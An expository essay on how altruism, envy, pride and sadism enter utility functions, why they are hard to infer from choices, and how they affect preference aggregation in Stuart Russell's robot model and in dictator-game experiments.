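# Altruism, indifference, sadism, pride, rivalry and envy in human utility functions, and how they complicate learning what people want

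## Utility functions that include other people

In economics and decision theory, a utility function represents all of a person's preferences by assigning higher numbers to outcomes she prefers more. Textbook examples usually concern a person's own consumption, but people also want their children to thrive, and many resent a colleague's promotion. Preferences about what happens to someone else are other-regarding (the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called them "external"), while self-regarding preferences concern one's own outcomes only. Other-regarding preferences complicate both preference learning, which infers what people want from their choices, behaviour or statements, and aggregation, which combines several people's preferences into one ranking for a group or a machine to act on.

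### What the numbers stand for

Suppose a widow leaves 100,000 dollars to her two children, Alice and Bob. Alice's utility function assigns a number to every way of dividing the estate. The number shows where a division falls in her ranking, not how much pleasure it would give her. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman describes an agent who lists her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows, and then numbers the rows. Any numbering that rises with the rows is a utility function. Calling Alice a utility maximiser therefore means only that she ranks no available option above the one she picks, whatever she cares about.

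Whether Bob's share belongs in Alice's utility function depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Hausman borrows the economist Kenneth Arrow's requirement that a description include "everything that matters to the agent". If Alice minds what Bob gets, then "Alice receives 50,000" leaves out part of the outcome. She may prefer "50,000 each" to "50,000 for Alice and 90,000 for Bob", although her own share is the same. The usual axioms require that she be able to compare any two options and that her rankings not run in a circle, and she can satisfy both while caring a great deal about her brother. Becker made the same point in his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), saying that people maximise welfare as they see it, "whether they be selfish, altruistic, loyal, spiteful, or masochistic". His research on discrimination relied on such tastes. He observed, for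 example, that some employees refuse to work under a woman even at good pay.

Psychological egoism is the view that all altruism is self-interest in disguise, so that Alice gives Bob money for the glow it brings her. One argument for it treats every desire as if it were hunger, where the eater wants satisfaction and food is only a means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives the counterexample of a parent who sets money aside because she wants her children to prosper long after her death. She will not be there to enjoy the result, so her own satisfaction can hardly be her aim. The example does not show that most gifts are selfless, but it is enough to refute the claim that none could be.

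Well-being, written w, is narrower than utility. It is how well a person's own life goes, leaving out her attitudes to how others fare. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it intrinsic well-being. If Alice signs over half her inheritance so that Bob can clear his debts, she gets what she most prefers but is poorer for it. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, give two reasons why satisfying someone's preferences may not make her better off: preferences are not always self-interested, and false beliefs can lead even a self-interested person to prefer what is worse for her. The line between w and utility is partly a matter of definition. If envy of Bob keeps Alice awake, the lost sleep harms her own life on almost any account, but the wish itself that he had less counts only toward her utility.

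### Six attitudes to a brother's good luck

Suppose that after the executor divides the estate, Bob gains 10,000 dollars from a forgotten bank account in his name, while Alice's money stays the same. Her reaction may depend on whether she had more than Bob before (60,000 dollars to his 40,000) or less (40,000 to his 60,000).

| Alice's attitude | What it consists in | Her utility when Bob gains and she is ahead | Her utility when Bob gains and she is behind |
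|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Bob's well-being counts in his favour | Rises | Rises |
| Indifference | Bob's well-being does not count | No change | No change |
| Sadism (malice) | Bob's well-being counts against him | Falls | Falls |
| Envy | She loses utility because Bob is better off than she is | No change | Falls |
| Pride | She gains utility because she is better off than Bob | Falls, as her lead shrinks | No change |
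| Rivalry | She cares about the gap in both directions: envy and pride together | Falls | Falls |

The caring factor C is the weight Alice's utility puts on Bob's well-being. It is positive if she is altruistic, zero if she is indifferent and negative if she is sadistic. Envy (E) and pride (P) need separate weights because they depend on a comparison between Alice and Bob. Envy and pride also explain the appeal of positional goods, whose value to their owner depends on how they compare with what others have. If Alice wants a large house mainly because it is larger than Bob's, the house is a positional good for her.

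These attitudes can coexist. If Alice both loves and envies her brother, she will welcome his gains while he is behind her. Once he is ahead, she will welcome further gains only if her love outweighs her envy. In his Future of Life Institute (2019) slides, Russell groups sadism, pride and envy as negative altruism, which means wanting another person to be worse off even when one gains nothing else by it.

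The entries for sadism and rivalry are identical because an Alice who wants Bob to be poor and an Alice who wants to be richer than Bob will both be sorry about the bank account, whether they are richer or poorer than he is. Russell's formulas for a robot serving two people give reason to doubt that other observations, such as how hard each Alice works for her own money, would distinguish the two motives.

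### Inferring preferences from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is one method of preference learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores situations and actions, and a program learns behaviour that earns a high total. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed this by assuming that observed behaviour is optimal and inferring the reward function from it. Applied to a person, the method searches for the utility function that would make her choices sensible.

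The estate gives a small example, in which 1,000 dollars is one unit of well-being for either sibling. Alice can contest the will, which would leave her with 55 units and Bob with 30 after legal fees, or she can accept an even split of 50 each. She accepts. If she cared only about her own share, she would have sued. If concern for Bob's well-being explains her choice, she gave up 5 units to spare him a loss of 20, so her caring factor is at least a quarter. If she then declines to give up another 10 units to bring him 20 more, her caring factor is at most a half. More choices would narrow the range.

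This conclusion depends on the assumption that Alice cares about Bob's well-being. A dislike of unequal shares would explain both choices equally well, even if she had no concern for his well-being as such. To tell the two motives apart, an observer would need to see a different kind of choice, such as an offer that takes Alice from 50 to 45 and Bob from 50 to 70. Alice accepts if her caring factor is above a quarter, but declines if she only dislikes unequal shares. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when enough data of a given kind would fix it to a single value. Alice's caring factor is not identifiable from choices that affect only her own share, however many a machine records.

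This is an old problem in the field. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many reward functions generally fit the same behaviour, and that early methods used a rule of thumb to select one. In the extreme case, a function that scores every outcome zero makes any behaviour optimal. Some later methods assume that people pick better options more often than worse ones, rather than always choosing perfectly. Allowing for Alice's mistakes in this way still does not reveal her motives.

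Choices also depend on beliefs, which an observer may not know. Hausman's example is Romeo, who takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. He could have eloped with her, so an observer who inferred his preferences from his choice alone would conclude that he preferred death to eloping. Similarly, Alice may have accepted the even split because she expected to lose in court, in which case her caring factor could be zero or negative.

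Designers must also decide what a machine should do with a preference once it has learned it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot which infers from a person's mornings that he wants coffee should fetch him some, not come to want coffee itself. Going from learning a want to serving it is easy with coffee but harder with envy, since serving Alice's envy means doing something to Bob.

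### Combining the preferences of several people

Suppose the executor must rank the possible divisions on behalf of both siblings. The Pareto condition requires that if both siblings prefer one division to another, her ranking must too. This is a modest constraint, but in 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a condition of this kind, together with a standard theory of choice under risk, leaves very little freedom in how she ranks the divisions.

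Expected utility theory, the standard theory, gives the spacing between utility numbers a meaning that a simple ranking lacks. The utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is. We can assign utility 1 to Alice's favourite division and 0 to her least favourite. If she is indifferent between an even split and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of her favourite and a 30 per cent chance of her least favourite, then the even split has utility 0.7 for her.

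Weymark (2013), in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*, sets out the assumptions of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. Each individual's preferences among risky options satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The group's preferences satisfy them as well. And if everybody is indifferent between two options, so is the group. It follows that the group must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

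group utility = a × (Alice's utility) + b × (Bob's utility)

where a and b are fixed numbers.

Suppose, as a special case, that each sibling is indifferent between an even split and a coin toss for the whole estate. By the third assumption, the executor must be indifferent too, so her utility for the even split is exactly halfway between her utilities for "all to Alice" and "all to Bob". In general, if Alice and Bob are each indifferent between two options, the executor must be too, so her utility can depend only on theirs. A lottery between two options averages all three people's utilities in the same proportions. Her utility must therefore be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant that never affects her ranking.

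Harsanyi's original condition applied only when everyone is indifferent between two options, and *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) points out that it allows zero or negative weights. A stronger Pareto condition, which ranks an option higher if it is better for someone and worse for no one, makes every weight positive. The theorem also assumes that people agree about probabilities. When they disagree, the weights shift towards whoever predicted events correctly, according to a 2018 result by Critch, Russell and Desai that Russell cites in his slides for the Future of Life Institute. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the axioms in 1967, arguing that an executor with one indivisible heirloom might reasonably prefer tossing a coin to giving it to either sibling outright. Expected utility theory forbids this preference if she regards the two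 outcomes as equally good.

The argument did not depend on why Alice gave the even split the number she did. Her number could reflect the money, affection for Bob or relief that he got no more than she did. Simpler proofs do assume that people are selfish. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's illustration, for example, divides fruit between two people, and it works because neither cares what the other eats. Selinger's *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem without selfish preferences* (1986) proves the result without that assumption, but the weights may then no longer be unique. If Alice cares about Bob so much that the siblings rank everything alike, the executor's ranking cannot show how much of the weight is Alice's.

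The theorem does not prove that one should maximise total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that utilities calibrated by gambles need not measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the example of a utility equal to the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have more total utility than one with 10 and one with none, although total well-being is the same. Other-regarding preferences create a second difference between utility and well-being, because Alice's utility then depends on Bob's well-being as well as her own.

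Alice's feelings about Bob can change what the executor should do with the forgotten bank account. Suppose the executor weights the siblings equally and can either release the 10,000 dollars to Bob or let the state take it. Releasing the money raises Bob's utility by 10, but lowers an envious Alice's by 12. The total is therefore higher if the state takes the money, although neither sibling's own life goes better as a result. The Pareto condition doesn't require the executor to release the money, because Alice would rather Bob didn't get it. If Alice loved Bob instead, his gain would count twice in the total, once through his utility and once through hers.

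An executor could avoid both results by adding up something other than preferences. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow the philosopher John Broome in applying the theorem to what is good for each person, and under that reading the sum need not include Alice's envy. The mathematics is the same either way, so it doesn't determine which quantity the executor should use.

Two questions therefore arise whenever people have preferences about one another, whether an executor, a government or a machine is making the decision. The first is whether anyone can distinguish the part of a person's utility that concerns other people from the rest. The second is whether that part should count.

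## Stuart Russell's example of a robot serving Alice and Bob

Both questions come up in a small model in Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell argues that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. In his example, a robot called Robbie tries to help Alice and Bob, the only people in the world.

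### The formulas

Russell splits each person's preferences into those about his or her own well-being and those about the other's. He concedes that people dispute whether the two separate neatly, and he puts the dispute aside. The utilities are then

U_A = w_A + C_AB × w_B

U_B = w_B + C_BA × w_A

where C_AB is Alice's caring factor towards Bob and C_BA is his towards her. Russell calls an Alice with a factor of zero selfish and one with a negative factor "truly nasty". He distinguishes nastiness from ordinary greed, since a greedy Alice shrinks Bob's share only in order to enlarge her own.

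Russell thinks negative altruism arises less from malice than from envy and pride. The development economist Jeffrey Sachs told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, fields, animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was "pretty happy", because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. This is a second-hand story about one man, and we can't tell from it whether he had envied the neighbour or simply hated him.

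An endnote to the book adds envy and pride to Alice's utility. Writing C for C_AB,

U_A = w_A + C × w_B − E × (w_B − w_A) + P × (w_A − w_B)

and collecting the terms gives

U_A = (1 + E + P) × w_A + (C − E − P) × w_B

Suppose Alice has no feelings about Bob's well-being as such (C = 0), but has E = 0.3 and P = 0.2. She then puts a weight of −0.5 on Bob's well-being, the same as a sadist with C = −0.5. Both the rivalrous Alice and the sadistic one gain half a unit of utility when Bob loses a unit of well-being, even if nothing else changes. This is what Russell means when he writes that envy and pride work in roughly the same way as sadism. However, the rivalrous Alice puts a weight of 1.5 on her own well-being, compared with 1 for the sadist, because every unit she gains also improves her position relative to Bob.

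Russell calls the formula somewhat oversimplified. It applies both envy and pride to the gap between Alice and Bob regardless of who is ahead, so only the sum E + P matters. Under the stricter definitions used for the two siblings, Alice's envy stops and her pride begins when she overtakes Bob.

### Dividing ten units

Russell has Robbie maximise the sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities. He gives no numerical example, but suppose Robbie has 10 units of some resource to divide, and each person's well-being is the natural logarithm of their share, so an extra unit is worth more to someone who has less. If Alice and Bob are indifferent to each other's well-being, Robbie gives them 5 units each.

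Now let Alice be selfish and let Bob care about her with a factor of 0.5. The sum of their utilities is

U_A + U_B = 1.5 × w_A + w_B

With logarithms, the best division is in proportion to the weights, so Alice gets 6 and Bob gets 4. Alice's well-being counts for more because both she and Bob want it. Bob gets one unit less than he would if he didn't care about Alice.

If Alice is the rivalrous woman described above and Bob is indifferent to her, the sum is 1.5 × w_A + 0.5 × w_B. Alice gets 7.5 units and Bob gets 2.5. She would get only 5 if she were indifferent to Bob, and about 6.7 if she were a sadist with C = −0.5.

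The result is worse for Bob if Robbie belongs to Alice. Earlier in the same chapter, Russell imagines a robot that abandons its hungry owner, Harriet, because people in Somalia need help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so he concludes that Robbie will need some loyalty to its owner. Suppose Robbie shows this loyalty by counting its owner's utility twice. Such loyalty magnifies all of the owner's preferences, including those about other people. For the rivalrous Alice, the doubled dislike of Bob's success exactly cancels his own interest in it. The weights become 3 on her well-being and zero on his, so Robbie gives her everything.

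### Whether Bob would refuse a transfer

Readers may think it unfair that Bob ends up with less because he is nicer. Russell replies that Bob may still be happier overall, as he is in the example, where his utility is about 2.28 to Alice's 1.79. Russell adds that if Bob resented the outcome, he would need a different model, one that included a term for resentment. In the simple model, Bob would be content with the division and "would resist any attempt to transfer resources from Alice to himself".

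This last claim is wrong for the division of 6 and 4. If Robbie moves a very small amount from Alice to Bob, her well-being falls at a rate of 1/6 per unit and his rises at 1/4. Bob gives Alice's loss half the weight of his own gain, so his utility rises at 1/4 − 1/12, or 1/6, which is exactly the rate at which Alice loses. At an interior maximum (a best division in which both people get something), a tiny transfer in either direction must leave the sum of their utilities unchanged, or Robbie could have done better. Any small transfer that makes a selfish Alice worse off must therefore benefit Bob by the same amount. His favourite division would give him about 6.7 units, and he would object only to a transfer that left Alice with less than about 1.25.

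Bob can be content with the outcome if the best division is a corner solution, with everything going to one person. Suppose well-being equals a person's share. Robbie then gives all 10 units to Alice if Bob cares about her even slightly. With a caring factor of 0.5, Bob would still like some back, because each returned unit gives him 1 through his own well-being and takes away 0.5 through Alice's. He would refuse it only if his factor were above 1. If each extra unit adds less well-being than the last, the factor has to be higher still, because Bob's first unit would do more for him than Alice's tenth does for her. In Russell's own illustration, Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. This is a fair example of a caring factor above 1, and a baby also needs many things that are of little use to her father, but it is a poor guide to how a merely kind person would feel.

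The other possibility requires Alice to care about Bob as well. At an interior maximum, Bob loses from a small transfer to himself only if C_AB × C_BA is greater than 1. Alice would then also lose from a transfer to her, and each tries to make the other take more. Bergstrom (1971), in *Interrelated Consumer Preference and Voluntary Exchange*, called this a "puzzling case" and had to assume that it doesn't occur to show that a market with voluntary gifts between pairs of people reaches an equilibrium.

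Without such devotion, Russell's reply does not answer the complaint about unfairness. Even a Bob with no resentment, going only by his own utility function, would prefer a more equal division to the one Robbie chose.

### What Alice's choices reveal

So far Robbie has known everyone's caring factors. In practice it would have to infer them, and multiplying a utility function by a positive number changes none of the choices that follow from it, even between gambles. Alice's choices therefore reveal only the ratio of her two weights:

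(C − E − P) / (1 + E + P)

*A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications*, an essay that uses the same linear model without envy or pride, points out that only the ratios of the weights have physical meaning. A ratio of one half means Alice is indifferent between one unit of well-being for herself and two for Bob.

Alices with different levels of caring and envy can have the same ratio. One has C = 0.5 and no envy, so her utility is w_A + 0.5 × w_B. Another has C = 0.8 and E = 0.2, so her utility is 1.2 × w_A + 0.6 × w_B. This is 1.2 times the first Alice's utility, so the two will make the same choice in every situation. Russell writes that it is "hard to distinguish" an Alice who cares a lot but suffers from envy from one who cares a little and does not, but under his formula it is impossible, however many choices Robbie observes.

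This would be harmless if Robbie treated the two women alike, but a robot instructed to ignore envy should treat them differently. Suppose Bob is indifferent to Alice. After removing the second Alice's envy, Robbie should act on her caring factor of 0.8, which would give her about 3.6 units, compared with 4 for the first Alice. The table adds three more women, all with a ratio of −1/3.

| Alice | C | E + P | Ratio | Her share if Robbie counts everything | Her share if Robbie ignores negative altruism |
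|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Kinder, but envious | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Sadistic | −1/3 | 0 | −1/3 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Rivalrous | 0 | 0.5 | −1/3 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Affectionate and very rivalrous | 1/3 | 1 | −1/3 | 8.6 | 4.3 |

The last three women would all give up the same amount to make Bob worse off. But one of them is fond of him, and a robot that ignored her rivalry should give her less than half of the resource.

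Counting everything does not solve the problem, because the sum depends on the size of each person's utility as well as on the ratio. If Robbie rescaled every utility function to give a person's own well-being a weight of 1, all three women would get 6 units, but this would amount to treating them all as sadists. Russell is more hopeful than many economists about comparing utilities between people. He suspects that people's scales differ, though typically not by very large factors, and suggests that machines could refine an initial guess by combining observation with findings from neuroscience. Such evidence might in principle show that a rivalrous Alice feels more strongly about her own gains, which choices alone do not show. If players in a game had utilities like Russell's, an algorithm that infers altruism from their play, such as the one in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards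 in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), could recover the ratio from their choices but not C itself.

If Alice's work makes no difference to Bob, watching how hard she works for her own money won't reveal rivalry over well-being. An extra hour of work brings her income but takes away rest, and both are part of w_A. Rivalry multiplies the gain and the loss by the same factor, 1 + E + P, so she stops at the same hour as a sadist would.

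Russell observes in an endnote that people usually compare visible things such as status and belongings, and that Alice may not see the toil that went into Bob's. If she wants a better car than Bob's, she will count the car in her favor but ignore the overtime she worked to buy it when she compares herself with him. This rivalry will make her work longer than someone who only wants a car to drive. If she would secretly pay Bob's dentist but would never help him buy a car, Robbie might guess that she cares about him and envies what he owns. Robbie would need to know a lot already to make such inferences, including how much Alice values a car for its own sake.

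Robbie could also compare how she behaves when she is ahead of Bob and when she is behind. The behavioural economics text *Distribution* rewrites a standard model of inequality aversion so that the weights show directly, and they change when one person overtakes the other. A person who is behind puts a negative weight on the other's outcome, as an envious person does in Russell's model. A person who is ahead puts a positive weight on it, which is the opposite of pride. If Russell's envy applied only when Alice was behind, and pride only when she was ahead, Robbie would observe two ratios instead of one:

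(C − E) / (1 + E) when she is behind

(C − P) / (1 + P) when she is ahead

The Alice with C = 0.8 and E = 0.2 would then reveal her envy, since her ratio would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 once she was ahead. But two ratios cannot determine three unknowns. If she also had P = 0.2, her ratio would be 0.5 in both positions, and Robbie could not tell her from the kind Alice, who feels no rivalry.

### Caring about utility instead of well-being

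In Russell's formulas, Alice cares about Bob's well-being, w_B, and not about his utility, U_B. Some economists and decision theorists prefer to use his utility. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, give the example of two altruists having dinner together. They argue that if Alice wants Bob to be happy, she should value whatever makes him happy, including both his own food and his pleasure in her enjoying the meal. But then her utility depends on his, which depends on hers. The decision theorists David Bell and Ralph Keeney argued in 2009 for leaving out the other person's altruism, to avoid double counting and an infinite series of comparisons.

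With moderate caring, the series does no harm. Suppose each has a caring factor of 0.5:

U_A = w_A + 0.5 × U_B

U_B = w_B + 0.5 × U_A

Substituting the second equation into the first gives U_A = w_A + 0.5 × w_B + 0.25 × U_A, and therefore

U_A = 4/3 × w_A + 2/3 × w_B

Bob's utility is the same with the letters exchanged. When Alice gains a unit of well-being, Bob is pleased by half a unit, which pleases Alice by a quarter, and so on. The echoes add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3. In general,

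U_A = (w_A + C_AB × w_B) / (1 − C_AB × C_BA)

When the product of two people's caring factors is between zero and 1, the circularity only enlarges both utilities by the same factor. The ratio of Alice's weights is still C_AB, so she makes the same choices as in Russell's version, and Robbie would divide the 10 units the same way. Double counting matters more when there are more people. If Alice cares about Bob's utility and Bob cares about Carol, then Alice indirectly cares about Carol too.

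When the product of the caring factors reaches 1, the equations no longer have a unique solution. If both factors are 1, substituting one equation into the other gives w_A + w_B = 0, which is false unless the two well-beings cancel. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, borrow an example of this from the economist David Pearce, in which each person's utility is 1 plus the other's, so no pair of numbers satisfies both equations.

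Above 1 there is a solution, but an absurd one. If both factors are 2, then

U_A = −(w_A + 2 × w_B) / 3

and two people who are devoted to each other are both better off when either suffers. Pearce explained why nobody should take this solution seriously. If Alice loses one unit, her utility first falls by 1, which lowers Bob's by 2, which lowers hers by a further 4, and the spiral never settles. *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* turned mutual love into a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other and wear flimsy clothing over abdominal "hedonimeters", or happiness gauges. With caring factors of 2, the algebra would have them both happier with less spaghetti.

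Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asked when utilities that depend on one another determine a unique utility function for each person over who gets what. He showed that well-behaved systems correspond to dominant-diagonal matrices, in which each person's own entry outweighs everyone else's combined, if necessary after a change of units. For two people who care about each other, this means the product of their caring factors must be below 1. Hori (2001), in *Non‐paternalistic Altruism and Utility Interdependence*, also gave conditions for such utility functions to exist, and characterised them completely.

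Nonlinear formulas bring another difficulty because they can have more than one solution. Ray and Vohra mention a couple in which each person's utility is the square root of the other's. Both utilities can be 0 or both can be 1, so the same couple in the same circumstances could be happy or miserable. For systems without these problems, Ray and Vohra prove that if people affect each other only through their utilities, then any equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that nobody would gain by changing alone, is Pareto optimal. This holds whether people love each other, hate each other or do some of each. However, Pareto optimality is judged here by utility, so an outcome can qualify because someone would hate to see her neighbour do better.

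Russell's version avoids these problems by having people care only about well-being. It has solutions for any caring factors, and a product above 1 leads only to the quarrel in which each person wants the other to have more. But it is somewhat less realistic, because if Bob mainly wants his child to recover, his w_B is low only to the extent that worry makes his own life worse.

### Giving negative altruism no weight

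Russell adopts Harsanyi's idea that a sum of utilities should ignore sadism, envy, resentment and malice, because goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another. Russell agrees that designers may reasonably put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" when some people want others to suffer.

In Russell's model, a lone sadist does limited damage. Bob's own interest in his well-being has a weight of 1, so Robbie would harm him solely to please Alice only if her caring factor were below −1. The danger grows with the number of people who wish Bob harm. If eleven neighbours each had a caring factor of −0.1 towards him, and only Bob himself cared about his well-being, the total weight on it would be −0.1, and Robbie would make him worse off even if nobody's own life improved.

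Russell is more hesitant about pride and envy. His slides for the Future of Life Institute, *Provably Beneficial AI*, include the instruction "Zero out negative-altruism preferences", with no exception for either. In the book, published the same year, he says only that "we might propose" giving them little or no weight, but adds that they are hard to separate from caring and so common that ignoring them could have large effects. He also says they may be essential to self-esteem, especially in the positive forms of self-respect and admiration for others. Russell notes that even revenge, a form of malice, helps to keep people in line, although he thinks a policy of deterrence and prevention could do this equally well.

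His caution is understandable, but ignoring only sadism would create another problem. The sadistic and rivalrous women in the table behave identically, so Robbie could not tell them apart by their choices. Yet if Robbie ignored sadism but respected envy and pride, the sadistic woman would get 5 units and the rivalrous woman 7.5.

It is also unclear what ignoring envy and pride would involve. If Robbie removed only the negative weight on Bob's well-being, the rivalrous Alice would keep her weight of 1.5 on her own and get 6 units. To bring her down to 5, Robbie would also have to remove the extra value she places on her own gains because they put her ahead. Removing only negative weights would also leave the envious Alice with C = 0.8 unchanged, because her affection outweighs her envy.

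Another worry is that a machine that learns from bad people will become bad itself. Russell answers that criminologists study criminals without becoming criminals. He imagines an official who demands bribes because his salary won't cover his children's university education. A machine watching him would learn that he badly wants his children to be educated, not that it should take bribes, and it would look for ways to help him that harm nobody. Russell even says that suitably designed machines could learn about the preferences of "sadistic demons" without behaving like them.

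An unconvinced reader of the book asked in an online discussion, *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, why a machine that watches people lie, steal and cheat should end up benevolent. Other participants replied, as Russell does, that people mostly lie and steal as a means to something else, and a machine can learn what that is without copying the method. This is a good answer to the fear that machines will imitate bad behavior, but it doesn't help with a person whose aim is the harm itself. The official's goal is innocent, so Robbie can find a harmless way to serve it, but Robbie can't make Bob miserable without harming him. Russell allows that machines "may need to treat differently those who actively prefer the suffering of others".

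The same reader's stronger objection was that if law or morality has to filter what the machine learns, then human behaviour is only one source of information among several, whereas Russell's third principle requires it to be the ultimate source. Elsewhere in the book, Russell calls "putting in values" the mistake that designers should avoid, and a rule that envy counts for nothing looks like such a value. One participant suggested that people also have preferences about their preferences, so a machine might learn from them which ones to discount. That would preserve the principle if most people disowned their envy, but it would fail with people who think their resentment is justified.

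Russell seems willing to accept some limits on adding up utilities. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* reports a later exchange in which Russell defended adding up everyone's utilities as a way of respecting many different values at once. But he also said that if someone's religious belief requires killing you, your right to life wins "every time", which limits how much weight such a belief can have. This limit doesn't come from the sum itself, since enough believers would eventually outweigh one victim.

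*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) extends the objection to learning from behaviour in general. Some people want to see others fail painfully, and many have views about strangers' sexuality or private conduct. Counting these preferences automatically would restrict other people's freedom. Consulting only the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed would not help, because a perfectly informed person can still be cruel. The paper concludes that inference from human data cannot solve the problem by itself and that someone must choose the moral principles.

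Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) warned that a machine with a malicious owner may find ways around prohibitions, as rich people find ways around tax laws. Russell told the magazine his gut feeling was that programmers could give harmful preferences less weight. He may be right about open cruelty, but when envy is mixed with affection, programmers would first have to know how much of each there was.

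Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, proposes changing how utilities are added up. Each person's utility would first pass through a function that rises ever more slowly, so that a machine gains most by helping the least satisfied. He offers this as a remedy for both evil intentions and the tyranny of the majority, and admits that it is "a hack". It would give Bob some protection, because the more his neighbours' wishes hurt him, the more his own would count. But it applies regardless of why someone is dissatisfied, so a frustrated sadist's wishes would also count for more.

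Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, objects to the starting point on Kantian grounds, arguing that people can help others because they have reason to, and not just because helping satisfies a preference. Her argument is about respect for human choice in general, but it raises a problem for dividing the 10 units. If Bob helps Alice out of duty, Robbie will record a positive caring factor and give her part of Bob's share, as though her success made him happy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes giving up the aim of matching an individual's preferences, partly because these may be morally unacceptable, and having machines follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant.

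The primer on caring also adds up a total across people, but it includes only each person's own well-being. Its author doubts that anyone's dislike of another person would survive much reflection, though that is only a guess, and leaves negative weights out of the model. The primer's main example shows that affection can cause trouble too. Two parents consider buying their child an expensive toy, which would add 10 to the child's well-being and take 9 from each parent's. Each parent gives the child's well-being the same weight as their own and gives the other parent's no weight, so all three are in favour, even though total well-being would fall by 8. Russell's Robbie would buy the toy because it would count the child's pleasure three times. The primer's social planner would count it only once, and so would not buy the toy.

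A robot that followed the planner's rule would not need to separate Alice's caring from her envy, because it would ignore both. It would give every Alice in the table 5 units. It would also give 5 to a father who wanted his daughter to have all 10, though he could then pass his 5 on to her.

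## Laboratory games in which people give money away

Most everyday choices affect any one stranger too little to reveal how much a person cares about others. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, proves a version of this. If each person's actions have only an infinitesimal effect on everyone else, and her feelings about others do not change how she ranks her own outcomes, she will act as a selfish person would, however much she cares about equality. She might act differently if she were setting policy for everyone. Economists therefore invite people into laboratories and give them power over a stranger's money. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, review three decades of this work and conclude that a large majority of people care about others' payoffs in some way.

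### The price of giving

In the dictator game, one person (the dictator) receives a sum of money and decides how much to pass to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. They play once, so the dictator has no reputation to protect and no favour to expect in return. A selfish dictator would keep everything. Fehr and Charness report that dictators give away around 20 per cent on average.

A gift in this game could come from goodwill or from discomfort at being ahead, and giving a dollar always costs a dollar. Andreoni and Miller (2002) varied this price in *Giving According to GARP*. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and someone else. In one problem, each of 40 tokens was worth one point if kept and three points if passed on. A point was worth 10 cents. Each student made eight such decisions, or eleven in the last session, and the price of giving a dollar ranged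 from 25 cents to 4 dollars. The experimenters then paid out one decision chosen at random.

Students gave more when giving cost less. The 34 who faced the most extreme prices had 40 tokens to divide each time, and passed an average of 3.4 at the highest price and 14.8 at the lowest. When giving a dollar cost a dollar, students gave away 23 per cent, about the same as in earlier dictator games.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is a test of whether one utility function could explain all of a person's choices. If Alice picks division X when she could have had Y, and later picks Y when she could have had X with money to spare, no sensible ranking explains both choices. The axiom also rules out longer cycles of such choices. Only 18 of the 176 students broke this axiom or a stricter related one, and only three did so by more than a small margin. Simulated students who chose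 at random failed 78 per cent of the time on eight decisions and 95 per cent on eleven, so the test was hard to pass by chance.

This is good evidence that the students were not simply confused. It reveals little about their motives, because the axiom tests only whether some function of the two payoffs fits their choices. Two Alices like those in Russell's model, with different mixtures of affection and envy but the same ratio of weights on the two payoffs, would make identical choices and both pass.

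Some students followed very simple rules. Forty (23 per cent) were perfectly selfish, 25 (14 per cent) always left both people with the same amount, and 11 (6 per cent) maximised the total by giving each token to whoever would get more from it. When Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the nearest of these rules, 47 per cent were closest to selfishness, 30 per cent to equality and 22 per cent to maximising the total.

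Equalisers and total-maximisers respond in opposite ways to the price of giving, which is the amount a person gives up for each dollar the other receives. With 40 tokens and a price of $4, an equaliser gives up $12.80 so that both people finish with $3.20. At a price of 25 cents, she gives up only 80 cents for the same result. A total-maximiser gives up nothing at the high price and all of her $4 at the low one. Someone who watched the two at a single price could easily misjudge which was more generous. If money stands in for well-being, Russell's formula fits the total-maximiser with a caring factor of 1 and the selfish student with a factor of 0, but no caring factor makes a person equalise at every price.

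Andreoni and Miller also used their estimated utility functions to predict behaviour in other games, with some success. They predicted that between 6 and 22 per cent of choices in an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment would be cooperative, and 20 per cent were. But they warned that people probably care about more than the final division of money.

### Taking, and choosing not to know

John List's *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007) shows how much giving depends on the available options. Every participant received 5 dollars, and each dictator received another 5. When dictators could only give or keep, 71 per cent gave something. When they could also take 1 dollar from the other person, 35 per cent gave. When they could take up to 5 dollars, only 10 per cent gave.

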